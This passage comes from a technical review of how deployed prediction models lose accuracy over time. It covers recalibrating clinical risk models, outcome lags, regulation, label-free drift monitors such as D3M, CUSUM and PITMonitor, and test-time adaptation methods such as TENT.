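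In an older study that is often cited, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) combined four types of model with 32 datasets and found that quality declined with time in 91% of the 128 pairs. They trained each model on a year of data and tested it at a random later date, repeating this 20,000 times per pair. Of the 32 datasets, 26 cover flight delays and share prices, and the other six cover the weather in Basel and waiting times at outpatient clinics. All the models predicted quantities, so the study did not test the calibration of risks, and some of the models kept their accuracy for years. The 91% figure is a reason to expect models in general to get worse over time, but it is not an estimate of the chance that a particular medical tool will fail.

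### Correcting the output

Recalibration adds a correction after the model's output. It works as follows:

1. Collect recent cases with known outcomes, along with the model's original prediction for each.
2. Fit a function that turns those predictions into risks that match the outcomes.
3. Check the function on cases from after that period.
4. Pass every new prediction through it.

The simplest function changes only the intercept. As *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models* explains, the statistician estimates a single number to add to the original log-odds. If that number is −0.36, a predicted 80% becomes 74% and a predicted 5% becomes 3.5%. This suits level drift, or a move to a place where the disease is more or less common. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* uses it for a model of heart complications in children with Kawasaki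 disease, because the complications occurred in 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another.

If predictions are also too extreme, the function needs a slope as well. Statisticians then fit *a* and *b* together in the formula above, a method called logistic recalibration. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* points out that this leaves discrimination unchanged, because every patient keeps the same place in the ranking. It is therefore a cautious way to correct a model trained by experts, since it adjusts the predicted risks but keeps everything the model learned from the experts' labels about which patients are at greater risk.

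Isotonic regression assumes only that true risk never falls as predicted risk rises, so its correction is not limited to two numbers. Suppose four groups of 50 patients have predicted risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the outcome occurs in 10%, 24%, 16% and 40% of them. The fall from 24% to 16% violates the assumption, so the method merges the two middle groups and gives both their combined frequency, 20%. The corrected risks are then 10%, 20%, 20% and 40%. The method can follow a curve of almost any shape, but in small samples it also follows chance fluctuations.

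Luchian, Salim and colleagues (2025), in *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)*, trained a model on infections from 2020 to 2023 to predict which ones would resist every antibiotic. In 2024, the share of such infections was about half that in the training data, and AUROC fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.59. Recalibrating the model with isotonic regression improved the Brier score from 0.326 to 0.207.

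Giving every patient the 2024 average of 38% would have scored 0.236, so the model's probabilities were worse than a constant guess before the correction and slightly better after it. The correction could not restore the model's lost ability to rank patients. The study is weak evidence of drift because it had only 60 infections from 2024, and the model's inputs included the same laboratory results that define full resistance.

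### How many outcomes each correction needs

Estimating more values takes more recorded outcomes. If only the intercept is estimated, 100 events among 1,000 patients are enough to get within about 0.2 of its true value. A corrected risk of 10% could then mean a true risk anywhere from about 8% to 12%.

Correcting the slope takes more data. *Predictive case control designs for modification learning* (2020) cites a requirement of 312 events when predictions are 25% too extreme on the odds scale. Isotonic regression in effect estimates a whole calibration curve. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for such a curve, and that is a sensible lower limit for isotonic regression too.

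Even measuring calibration takes more cases than many studies have. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, calculate the sample size needed for a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will get worse, as 43% of them do. Measuring whether the predicted risks are right on average takes 423 patients, of whom 182 get worse. Measuring the calibration slope to within 0.15 either way takes 949 patients, of whom 408 get worse. The numbers differ between models and are larger when patients' risks are more alike.

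Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested updating when few outcomes are available. They built a model of the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant, using American patients from 2007 to 2009, and tested it on patients from 2010 to 2015. The share who died within a year was 17.8% in the first group and 13.2% in the second. Without any update, the calibration intercept was −0.754 and the slope 0.791, so a predicted risk of 18% corresponded to a true risk of about 12%.

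They then updated the model every quarter, using about 456 patients and 60 deaths each time, and tested each version on the next quarter's patients:

| Quarterly update | Numbers estimated | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Whole model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

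Correcting the intercept alone helped as much as correcting both the intercept and the slope. Refitting the whole model on 60 deaths produced predictions so exaggerated that the calibration slope was close to zero, and the Brier score was no better than without an update. When each refit used eight quarters of data, its Brier score of 0.113 matched those of the simpler methods, but its calibration slope was still 0.76, compared with 0.92 for correcting the intercept and slope together. None of these versions ranked patients well, but recalibration made a weak model's probabilities more accurate at little risk.

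A predictor usually needs recalibrating more than once. *Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment* (2023) reports a simulation in which a disease's yearly rate fell from 5% to 2% over five quarters. Without updates, the model's calibration intercept moved further from zero at each check. Recalibrating once worked for a while, but recalibrating every quarter kept the predictions closest to the truth.

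### When to retrain instead

Recalibration can't fix a model that ranks patients in the wrong order. If a new treatment means that high blood pressure no longer signals danger, some patients with high readings need lower predictions, while others with the same predicted risk do not. Recalibration uses only the prediction, so it can't distinguish between them. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* therefore says that researchers may have to re-estimate the effect of each input when those effects differ in the new data. System D, whose AUROC fell by 0.07, may need this, unless the drop came from a change in the scans that the hospital can reverse.

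Engineers should repair the data feed before using either method. If they recalibrate a model to make up for late blood tests and the laboratory then speeds up, the correction itself will make the model miscalibrated.

A statistical procedure can help choose the size of the update. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* describes the closed testing procedure, which compares the original model with three updates: a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and new weights for every input. It picks a larger update only if the data clearly support it. But Schnellinger and colleagues found that this safeguard gives limited protection when there are few outcomes. Using one calendar quarter of data at a time, the procedure refitted the whole model five times in 24 quarters, and its overall calibration slope was only 0.12.

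Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose fixed limits that trigger a review when AUROC falls by more than 5% or the calibration slope is more than 20% off. Among Kopanitsa's four systems, these limits would have flagged System A for its slope, System D for its AUROC and System B for both. They would have flagged none of the systems in the first six months and would never have flagged System C, although its slope had fallen to 0.85. Al-Horani and Tadesse recommend that institutions adjust the limits to their own patients and risk tolerance.

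### Waiting for the outcome

All these methods must wait for outcomes. The outcome lag, the time between a prediction and when it can be checked, was one to three days for System A, 3 to 14 days for System B and two to eight weeks for System C. In a large hospital, this lag can matter more than the number of cases. System D's predictions were followed by roughly 8,000 bad outcomes in at most two years, or more than 300 a month, which is plenty for estimating a slope. But confirming that a patient had no bad outcome within 30 days still requires waiting the full 30 days.

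Checking calibration before all the outcomes have occurred can make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose 12 of 100 patients will have a bad outcome within 30 days, and six of them have had it by day 10. If an analyst records the other 94 patients as having had no bad outcome, the risk looks like 6%, and a perfectly calibrated model appears to overstate it by a factor of two. Recalibrating at that point would make the model understate the 30-day risk.

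The lag also means a hospital could not match the lung transplant results. Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model for each quarter's patients using the outcomes of patients who had transplants in the previous quarter. But one-year survival for those earlier patients would not be fully known until a year after their quarter ended. A hospital's updates would therefore come about a year later than the study's, and by then the death rate might have changed again.

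Analysts also have to decide how far back to go when choosing outcomes for recalibration. Older outcomes enlarge the sample but may predate changes at the hospital. Guan and colleagues describe a system that updates a calibration curve as outcomes arrive and raises an alarm when the error exceeds a limit. It then identifies the most recent stretch of stable data, so that the recalibration doesn't mix cases from before and after the change. A later section covers monitors that work without outcomes.

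### Outcomes that the model's alerts have changed

A risk model can change the outcomes later used to judge it. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating, and the model predicts exactly that. An alert goes off for anyone above 30%, the staff treat all 100 early, and only 20 deteriorate. In the records, the model now appears to overstate risk by a factor of two. If engineers recalibrate it to predict 20%, the next 100 patients like these will set off no alert and get no early treatment, and 40 of them will deteriorate.

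The bias can also go the other way. System A predicts transfer to intensive care, and the staff who decide on transfers see a list of the patients it rates as high-risk. A high score may lead to a transfer that would not have happened otherwise, and the score then counts as a correct prediction.

This makes Kopanitsa's own results harder to interpret. Systems A and B, which prompt staff to act, lost the most calibration. Successful treatment of high-risk patients would produce the same pattern, with fewer events than predicted among patients with the highest scores, so part of the apparent loss might be a benefit of the alerts. Two facts suggest that prevention isn't the whole explanation. System A's outcome stayed about equally common, between 8.7% and 9.1% of predictions. The loss of calibration also kept growing for more than six months, whereas prevention would better explain a drop at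 launch. Kopanitsa acknowledges the problem but did not model it.

A hospital could measure the effect by withholding alerts for a small random group of patients, whose outcomes would show the risk without the model's influence. That is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts save lives. The hospital could instead record who received an alert and what treatment followed, and account for this when recalibrating. But patients who get treatment usually differ from those who don't, so the result depends on how well the records capture those differences.

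### Outcomes that people decide

For many medical models, the recorded outcome is itself a professional's judgement, so correcting a model with outcomes still depends on experts, even though nobody has to label cases specially for it. System B's outcome is sepsis as diagnosed by clinicians, and System C's is a confirmed diagnosis. A transfer to intensive care is a decision by staff. In Zhan and colleagues' study, patients gave the thirst score and a trained nurse recorded it within 30 minutes of their arrival in the recovery unit, so the outcome lag is very short, but each score still requires two people.

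Pathology depends on such judgements even more. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Time for Pathology AI* that experts often disagree about a tissue sample, so a model may be judged against a consensus of several pathologists. Further laboratory tests or the patient's later course can sometimes support that consensus. Definitions of tumour grades and stages also keep changing, and models have to follow them.

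A new definition can change the recorded outcomes even if the patients stay the same. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* gives the example of sepsis, for which experts published new criteria in 2016 and new criteria for children in 2024. A model trained on the old diagnoses would seem to drift when its hospital adopted the new ones. Recalibrating it on the new records would make it reflect the experts' latest definition of sepsis, but only as far as an overall shift in its predictions can.

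If clinicians see the model's estimate before they make a diagnosis and rely on it too much, their diagnoses will agree with the model more often than they should, and its calibration will look better than it is. Diagnoses made without seeing the model's output are more useful for checking it, but they take extra work.

Deaths and laboratory measurements depend less on judgement. The lung transplant model could be corrected from death records alone. For models that predict such outcomes, operational data can replace the expert as a source of correction, at least for the size of the predicted risks.

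### Rules on updating and monitoring

American manufacturers can update a device's AI software under pre-reviewed plans called predetermined change control plans. Al-Horani and Tadesse explain that in such a plan the manufacturer defines the scope of the expected changes and how it will make and validate them. Recalibration fits this format well. For example, a plan could specify that the manufacturer will estimate a new intercept every quarter from at least 200 events and release it only if it improves predictions for the following month's patients.

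A plan is less useful for changes that nobody foresaw, such as a new treatment that alters which patients are at risk. Al-Horani and Tadesse make this criticism and also note that the United States has no law requiring independent audits of clinical AI, although FDA guidance stresses monitoring after launch.

The European Union's AI Act treats most clinical AI as high-risk and requires providers to monitor such systems in use and manage their risks continuously. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The EU's medical device regulation already requires manufacturers to collect and review data on how their devices perform in use.

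For systems that continue to learn after launch, Article 43 of the AI Act has a counterpart to the American plans. A change that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment covered is not a substantial modification, so it needs no new assessment. Neither the American nor the European rules set a general limit on how far a model's calibration may drift before the manufacturer must correct it.

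## Detecting the loss when no one supplies labels

A hospital eventually learns which patients got worse and can check a model's predictions against those outcomes. Engineers running a camera-only car have no such record of what it should have done at each junction. They can still monitor its inputs, representations and outputs without waiting for outcomes, but some losses can't be detected in any of them.

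### Two worlds with the same camera footage

Suppose a road sign marks a lane that cars may use outside rush hour. On 1 January a new law reserves these lanes for buses, but the city leaves the signs as they are. A frozen controller keeps using the lane. The camera frames and the controller's outputs are the same as they would have been under the old law, but each entry into the lane is now illegal.

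A monitor that receives only frames and outputs gets the same data either way, so

P(alarm | law changed) = P(alarm | law unchanged)

If engineers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 5% chance of noticing the new law, and neither more footage nor a better algorithm improves that chance.

Real changes often leave some trace in the sensor data. For example, other drivers may hear about the law and keep out of the lane, and a monitor could detect that. But it would be detecting only the change in traffic, which a public holiday might also cause.

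*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this limit. Suppose someone knows exactly how inputs and right answers were related in training, and how often each input occurs now. They can calculate an arbitrary model's current accuracy only if a further assumption determines *p*(*y*|*x*), the current probability of each answer given the input. Every method of estimating accuracy without labels therefore relies on an assumption about the kind of shift, and no method works for all kinds.

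Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, so the new accuracy can be easy to calculate. Suppose a model is right on 98% of dry roads and 80% of snowy ones, and snow covers 5% of the training roads. Its accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80% = 97.1%. If snow covers 40% of the roads this winter, accuracy should fall to 90.8%, which we can calculate without labeling any new frames. If the law has also changed, the 90.8% is wrong, and we can't detect the error from the footage.

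Experiments on fraud detection agree with the theory. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports a test in which researchers kept the inputs unchanged and gradually relabelled fraudulent transactions as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%. Their label-free monitor raised no alarm in any of five periods. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a similar test in two fields, in which none of the label-free indicators changed.

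### Measuring how far the inputs have moved

Covariate shift, by contrast, can be detected without labels. Naveed and colleagues note that engineers use changes in inputs and predictions as proxies for a loss of accuracy.

One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the distribution of inputs in training, *Q* the distribution now, and *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2 the average of the two, then

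JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*Q* ‖ *M*)

where *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also served to compare a robot's attention with its operator's gaze. The result is 0 if *P* and *Q* are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they have nothing in common. A rise in snowy roads from 5% to 40% gives 0.097.

Whether a distance of 0.097 is large depends on the size of the samples. A permutation test checks this by pooling the old and new frames, then repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups and measuring the distance between the groups, perhaps a thousand times. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the random ones, the monitor raises an alarm.

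Images have too many pixels for a direct comparison like this, but engineers can compare the network's representations instead. A trained network discards much that is irrelevant to its task, such as the shapes of clouds, so comparing representations raises fewer pointless alarms. But it also misses changes in discarded details, even if those details have begun to matter.

A large distance can occur when nothing is wrong. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 15 existing label-free monitors on 14 datasets, each with a known shift. In a dataset on adults' incomes, the shift increased the model's accuracy by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 monitors raised an alarm in almost every trial.

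A change in the incoming data lowers accuracy only if it brings more of the kinds of cases on which the model makes mistakes. A monitor without labels can't identify those kinds, so it may react just as strongly to a shift from one kind of case the model handles well to another.

### Watching the model's confidence

Confidence seems closer to what engineers want to know, which is how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated and the probability it assigns to its chosen answers averages 92%, it is right 92% of the time. For such a model, a fall in that average to 85% would mean that accuracy had dropped by seven percentage points.

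But this method works only while the model stays calibrated, and the hospital systems in the previous section lost calibration within months. If a model is overconfident, the method misses part of its decline, as with the bus-lane controller, whose confidence has not dropped.

### Disagreement between models that fit equally well

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree on inputs where the data determines the answer and to differ elsewhere, so growing disagreement among them suggests that a system is receiving inputs for which its training data provides little information.

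Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea. It works as follows:

1. **Train.** The last stage of the network learns a probability distribution over its scores instead of a single set. The average prediction serves as the deployed model, and random draws from the distribution act as alternative models.
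2. **Calibrate.** The software takes a batch of *m* unlabelled cases like those in training and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions. For each set, it computes the share of cases on which the alternative and the deployed model disagree, and it keeps the largest share, φ. It repeats this for 1,000 batches and stores the 1,000 values of φ.
3. **Deploy.** For each new batch of *m* inputs, it computes φ in the same way. If the new φ is as high as the top 10% of the stored values, it raises an alarm.

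With batches of 50, for example, the alternative that differs most from the model might differ on 9 cases or fewer in 90% of the stored batches. If the largest difference in this week's batch is 15 cases, the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor doesn't need the training data once it is running, which helps where privacy rules forbid keeping patients' records on the device. It also doesn't change the model's predictions.

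The theory assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, so D3M can't detect the change in the bus lane. Under that assumption, a loss of accuracy implies more disagreement, because the true rule fits the training data perfectly and the model differs from it more often when it makes more errors. This argument also requires the true rule to be among the alternatives available to the monitor.

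The reverse, that more disagreement means lower accuracy, is harder to establish. A lemma in the paper states that accuracy must have fallen if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is a small error rate on the training distribution, and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event differs between the old and new inputs. But disagreement between the two models is itself such an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ. The lemma's condition therefore can't hold when κ is above zero, and experiments are needed to show whether disagreement signals a loss of accuracy.

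Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also give guarantees for an idealised D3M that searches all well-fitting models instead of sampling a few thousand. If no well-fitting model disagrees more on the new inputs, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen rate (10% in the steps above) plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training cases. This bound does not cover every harmless shift, because disagreement can grow while accuracy stays the same.

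The number of new cases the idealised monitor needs to detect a harmful shift grows with 1/(ξ − 2ε<sub>f</sub>)², where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement and ε<sub>f</sub> is the model's original error rate. With ξ = 0.3, raising the error rate from 5% to 10% roughly quadruples the number of cases. If the model was so poor that the alternatives already disagreed as much on the old data as on the new, the detection rate stays about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many cases arrive.

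### D3M on benchmarks and hospital data

The table gives the share of harmful shifts that D3M detected, averaged over ten runs, with the false-alarm rate on familiar data below 10%.

| Unlabelled cases per batch | Heart disease, other hospitals | Everyday photographs, new collection | Tissue images, another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
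| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Results were erratic on small batches. With 50 heart disease cases, the standard deviation between runs was 33 points. Detectron, an older method, did better on those cases, with 82%, but it needs the training data and retrains models for every check.

These figures are probably optimistic. The team chose D3M's settings partly for how well they detected the shift, which a hospital can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. The team also discarded runs in which the false-alarm rate on familiar data was too high, though a hospital could make that check before launch.

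The team then tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on each half-year of data from then until the end of 2021. Its accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other monitors. In a second test, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85, whose death rate was almost ten times as high. The model's performance clearly dropped, and D3M detected this, but so did every other method.

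One stable model is weak evidence about harmless shifts in general. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues provide a broader test with 14 datasets, seven with shifts that reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 points and seven with shifts that did not. Their own monitor, CALD, also uses disagreement. It briefly retrains the last stage of a model to stay correct on some labelled old cases while contradicting its earlier predictions on the new batch. These aims conflict when the new cases resemble the old ones, so if the model achieves both easily, the new cases must be different and CALD raises an alarm. The team applied it to TabICL and TabPFN, two ready-made models for tables of data.

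Averaging their results over the seven shifts in each group gives:

| Monitor | What it measures | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Distance between old and new data | 94% | 83% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Distance from each class in the representation | 65% | 39% |
| Maximum probability | Confidence | 95% | 55% |
| CALD on TabICL | Disagreement | 95% | 43% |
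| CALD on TabPFN | Disagreement | 77% | 53% |

At its best, disagreement improves on plain confidence only by raising fewer false alarms, and it still raises them on over 40% of harmless shifts. Two of the seven shifts counted as harmless reduced accuracy by about 4.5 points, a drop many hospitals would want to know about. In the main comparison, the team chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset with access to the shifted data, although they report similar average detection with a fixed rate.

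Label-free alarms are best treated as a reason to investigate. A hospital can add simpler warning signs, such as the number of missing or late inputs, and robots can use related signals to call an operator.

### Why a daily test fails

Where outcomes do arrive, a monitor can check calibration directly. But if nothing is wrong, a daily statistical test that raises an alarm at the 5% significance level will give a false alarm on about 5% of days, or about 18 times a year. If the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is 51%.

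Testing daily at a stricter threshold of 0.05/365, or about 0.014%, keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% for one year, but the chance keeps growing after that.

An anytime-valid monitor avoids this. If nothing changes, the probability that it *ever* raises an alarm is at most α, however long it runs, even if staff check it after every patient and stop whenever they like.

### The calibration CUSUM chart

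*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) adapts the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories have long used to catch small, lasting faults. The user first specifies an error worth catching by choosing an intercept, ln δ, and a slope, γ, for the recalibration formula from the previous section. For example, δ = 2 and γ = 1 describe an error in which the true odds are twice the predicted odds.

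After each outcome, the chart compares how probable that outcome was under the suspected error and under the model's own prediction:

*W*<sub>t</sub> = ln[*P*(outcome if the error is present) / *P*(outcome if the prediction is right)]

*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *W*<sub>t</sub>)

Suppose the model predicts a 20% risk. Doubling the odds raises the risk to 33%. If the event happens, *W* is ln(0.33/0.20), or 0.51. If it doesn't, *W* is ln(0.67/0.80), or −0.18. If the true risk is 20%, *W* averages −0.04 and the sum *S* keeps falling back to zero. If the true risk is 33%, *W* averages +0.05 and *S* climbs.

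The chart signals when *S* exceeds a limit. The software recalculates this limit at each step from thousands of simulated streams in which the predictions are correct. The limit keeps the chance of a false alarm at each step, given none so far, at a fixed α. With α = 0.005, a false alarm occurs about once in 200 steps. In simulations with one case per step, the chart signaled after 225 to 234 cases on average when predictions were well calibrated. It signaled after 37 cases when the true odds were double the predicted odds, and after 28 cases when the slope fell to one half.

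These predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a hospital where most risks are close to zero, each outcome carries less information, so detection would take longer.

Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs. They left birds and planes out of its training, then made them half of the test images from image 3,501 onward. The chart signalled at image 3,533. For this test they set α to 0.00001, or one false alarm in about 100,000 images.

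However, the user has to choose the right kind of error to monitor. Of four charts for different errors, two signalled after the birds and planes appeared and two did not. Running all four covers more kinds of error but causes more false alarms. Because α applies to every step, even a single chart will eventually raise a false alarm, so the method isn't anytime-valid.

### PITMonitor

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, presents a calibration monitor with an anytime-valid guarantee. PITMonitor uses the probability integral transform, which is the position of the actual outcome within the distribution the model predicted. If a model gives a 90% chance that a delivery takes less than an hour, and it takes exactly an hour, the value is 0.9. The monitor then works like a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed:

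1. It ranks the new value among all earlier ones and scales the rank to a number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every number in this range is equally likely.
2. Before each new number arrives, it bets on where the number will fall, according to where earlier ones fell. If a given range has come up three times as often as expected, a new number in that range multiplies the stake by three. The multiplier is *e*<sub>t</sub>.
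3. Since the date of any change is unknown, it spreads a total stake of 1 over all possible starting times, with 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) for time *t*. Its capital, which starts at zero, is then *M*<sub>t</sub> = *e*<sub>t</sub> · (*M*<sub>t−1</sub> + 1/(*t*(*t* + 1))).
4. It raises an alarm when *M*<sub>t</sub> reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and a gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game runs.

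Farran ran 10,000 simulated streams with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them and detected the change in all the rest. The average delay was 77 cases for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for a change that began in a small part of the input space and spread in three steps. An older detector called ADWIN took 27, 27 and 115 cases for the same changes and raised false alarms in 0.9% of streams. ADWIN was better in this test, but it has no guarantee for a stream of unlimited length.

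PITMonitor reacts to any lasting change in calibration, including an improvement, so someone has to look at the data after an alarm. It gives no alarm for a model that was badly calibrated from the start and stayed that way. It also detects a change more slowly after a long period without one, because its bets then reflect years of old data, and the cases that follow the change gradually become part of the record it compares them with.

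### Choosing a monitor

| Monitor | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Old and new inputs or representations | Changes in the inputs | New right answers for the same inputs; whether a change does harm |
| Confidence | The model's probabilities | Inputs on which the model is unsure | New right answers; confident mistakes |
| D3M | A special last stage and stored disagreement rates | Inputs on which well-fitting models differ | New right answers; mistakes that all the alternatives share |
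| Calibration CUSUM | An outcome for each prediction and a suspected type of error | Small, lasting errors of that type | Other types of error |
| PITMonitor | An outcome for each prediction | Lasting changes in calibration | Errors present from the start; brief changes |

None of the first three can detect a new right answer unless the inputs change too, but a few expert labels can. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine such labels with machine-made ones. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

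error by machine labels on the unlabelled cases + (error by expert labels − error by machine labels) on the labelled cases

Suppose the error rate measured with machine labels is 10% on the unlabelled cases and 8% on the cases that experts labelled. Measured with the experts' labels, the rate on those same cases is 13%, so the machine labels gave a figure 5 percentage points too low. Adding those 5 points to the 10% gives an estimate of 15%. This estimate is right on average however bad the machine labels are, because the experts' sample is used to correct for their error.

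In one test, the team added more and more noise to the images a model had to classify, with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error since launch passed the permitted level at step 600. A monitor that used only the labelled images raised an alarm at about step 800, and one that used both kinds raised it at about step 760. A monitor without labels raised no alarm. The team allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would mean longer delays.

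A regular sample can also reveal a problem before any average changes. If experts label 20 randomly chosen frames a week and the bus-lane sign appears in 2% of frames, they have a 98% chance of seeing it at least once within ten weeks. A single frame would have little effect on the estimated error rate, but it would be enough for an expert who knows the new law to see that the controller is following the old one.

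## Letting the model adapt itself to unlabelled sensor data

When a label-free monitor raises an alarm, someone still has to find the cause and repair the model. Test-time adaptation is an attempt to repair the model without human help. Software updates the deployed model's parameters from unlabelled inputs as they arrive, so a car's vision model could adjust to fog while the car is driving through it. Nobody has to label the foggy images, and the software doesn't need the original training data, which the manufacturer may be unable to share.

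Without labels, the software needs something else to optimise, and the most common choice is the model's own confidence.

### How TENT updates a model

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method on which much later work builds. TENT changes only a network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers. A signal consists of many channels, and for a value *v* in one channel the layer computes

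γ · (*v* − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ (scale) and β (shift) are parameters learned in training. For each batch of images, TENT does the following:

1. **Re-estimate the statistics.** It computes μ and σ from the current batch and uses them in place of the values from training.
2. **Predict.** The network gives each image a probability *p*<sub>c</sub> for every class *c*.
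3. **Measure the entropy.** For each image this is *H* = −Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> ln *p*<sub>c</sub>, which is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. TENT averages it over the batch.
4. **Adjust scale and shift.** It changes every γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy. The change takes effect with the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues let the method change every parameter, the model never performed better than it had without adaptation.

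The first step is useful even without the others. Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and fog lowers these to 1 and 0.5. A value of 1.5 is now above average, but normalizing it with the training statistics gives −0.5, as if it were below average. Normalizing it with the new statistics gives +1.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, measured how much each part of TENT contributes on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes with 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. On average across the 75 combinations, re-estimating the statistics alone raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and full TENT raised it by 13.3. Re-estimation therefore accounted for over nine tenths of the gain, and its errors can't build up because it carries nothing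 over from one batch to the next.

Lowering the entropy helped most where the model was failing badly. On the hardest combination, accuracy was 27.1% without adaptation, 63.7% with new statistics and 67.0% with TENT. TENT did worse than no adaptation in six of the 75 combinations, mostly mild changes that the model already handled well. On slightly brightened images, it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

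To avoid bad updates, a later method, EATA, skips images whose predictions have high entropy or resemble the average of earlier predictions. It also penalises changes to parameters important for the original task. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's test, their version of EATA differed from the statistics-only method by 0.09 points on average, and they suggest that the filtering left little adaptation to do.

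The filter for similar predictions is probably responsible. It rejects an image if the cosine similarity between the model's prediction for it and the average prediction exceeds 0.05. If ten classes are equally common, the average prediction gives each about 10%, and no prediction can have a similarity below 1/√10, or 0.32, so the filter would reject practically every image. With 1,000 classes the lower limit is 0.03, so confident predictions can pass. A threshold that works on one task can disable the method on another, and nobody would notice without labels.

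### Why lower entropy does not mean fewer errors

Suppose a model gives a dark shape on the road a 60% probability of being a pedestrian and a 40% probability of being a shadow. The entropy is 0.67. If an update changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls to 0.33, whether or not the shape is a pedestrian. The cross-entropy loss, which is calculated using a label, would fall from 0.51 to 0.11 if the shape was a pedestrian, but rise from 0.92 to 2.30 if it was a shadow.

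The new scales and shifts also apply to later images, so errors can compound. If the shape was a shadow, the next similar shadow may start at 65% "pedestrian", and the next update raises that figure further.

Adaptation can also make a model overconfident without changing its answers. Suppose a model gives each of 100 shapes a 60% probability of being a pedestrian, and 60 of them are pedestrians. The model is well calibrated, but if updates raise the probability to 90%, it will overstate the chance by 30 points. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that link images and text, isolates this effect by looking at images whose top answer is the same before and after adaptation, where added confidence brings no added accuracy.

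In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked calibration error while TENT adapted to one unchanging type of noise. The error rose steadily to three times its starting value. Since the noise never changed, TENT's updates must have caused the increase.

A fixed correction to the probabilities soon goes out of date when the model's parameters keep changing, and recalibration from recorded outcomes is impossible until those outcomes are available. Nam and colleagues instead estimate confidence for each image. They make 20 variants of its early representation, each with a different visual style, and count how often the model's answer stays the same. They then reduce the confidence if the answer also stays the same when they scramble the content. If 19 of 20 style variants and 2 of 20 scrambled ones keep the answer, the confidence is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10), or about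 86%.

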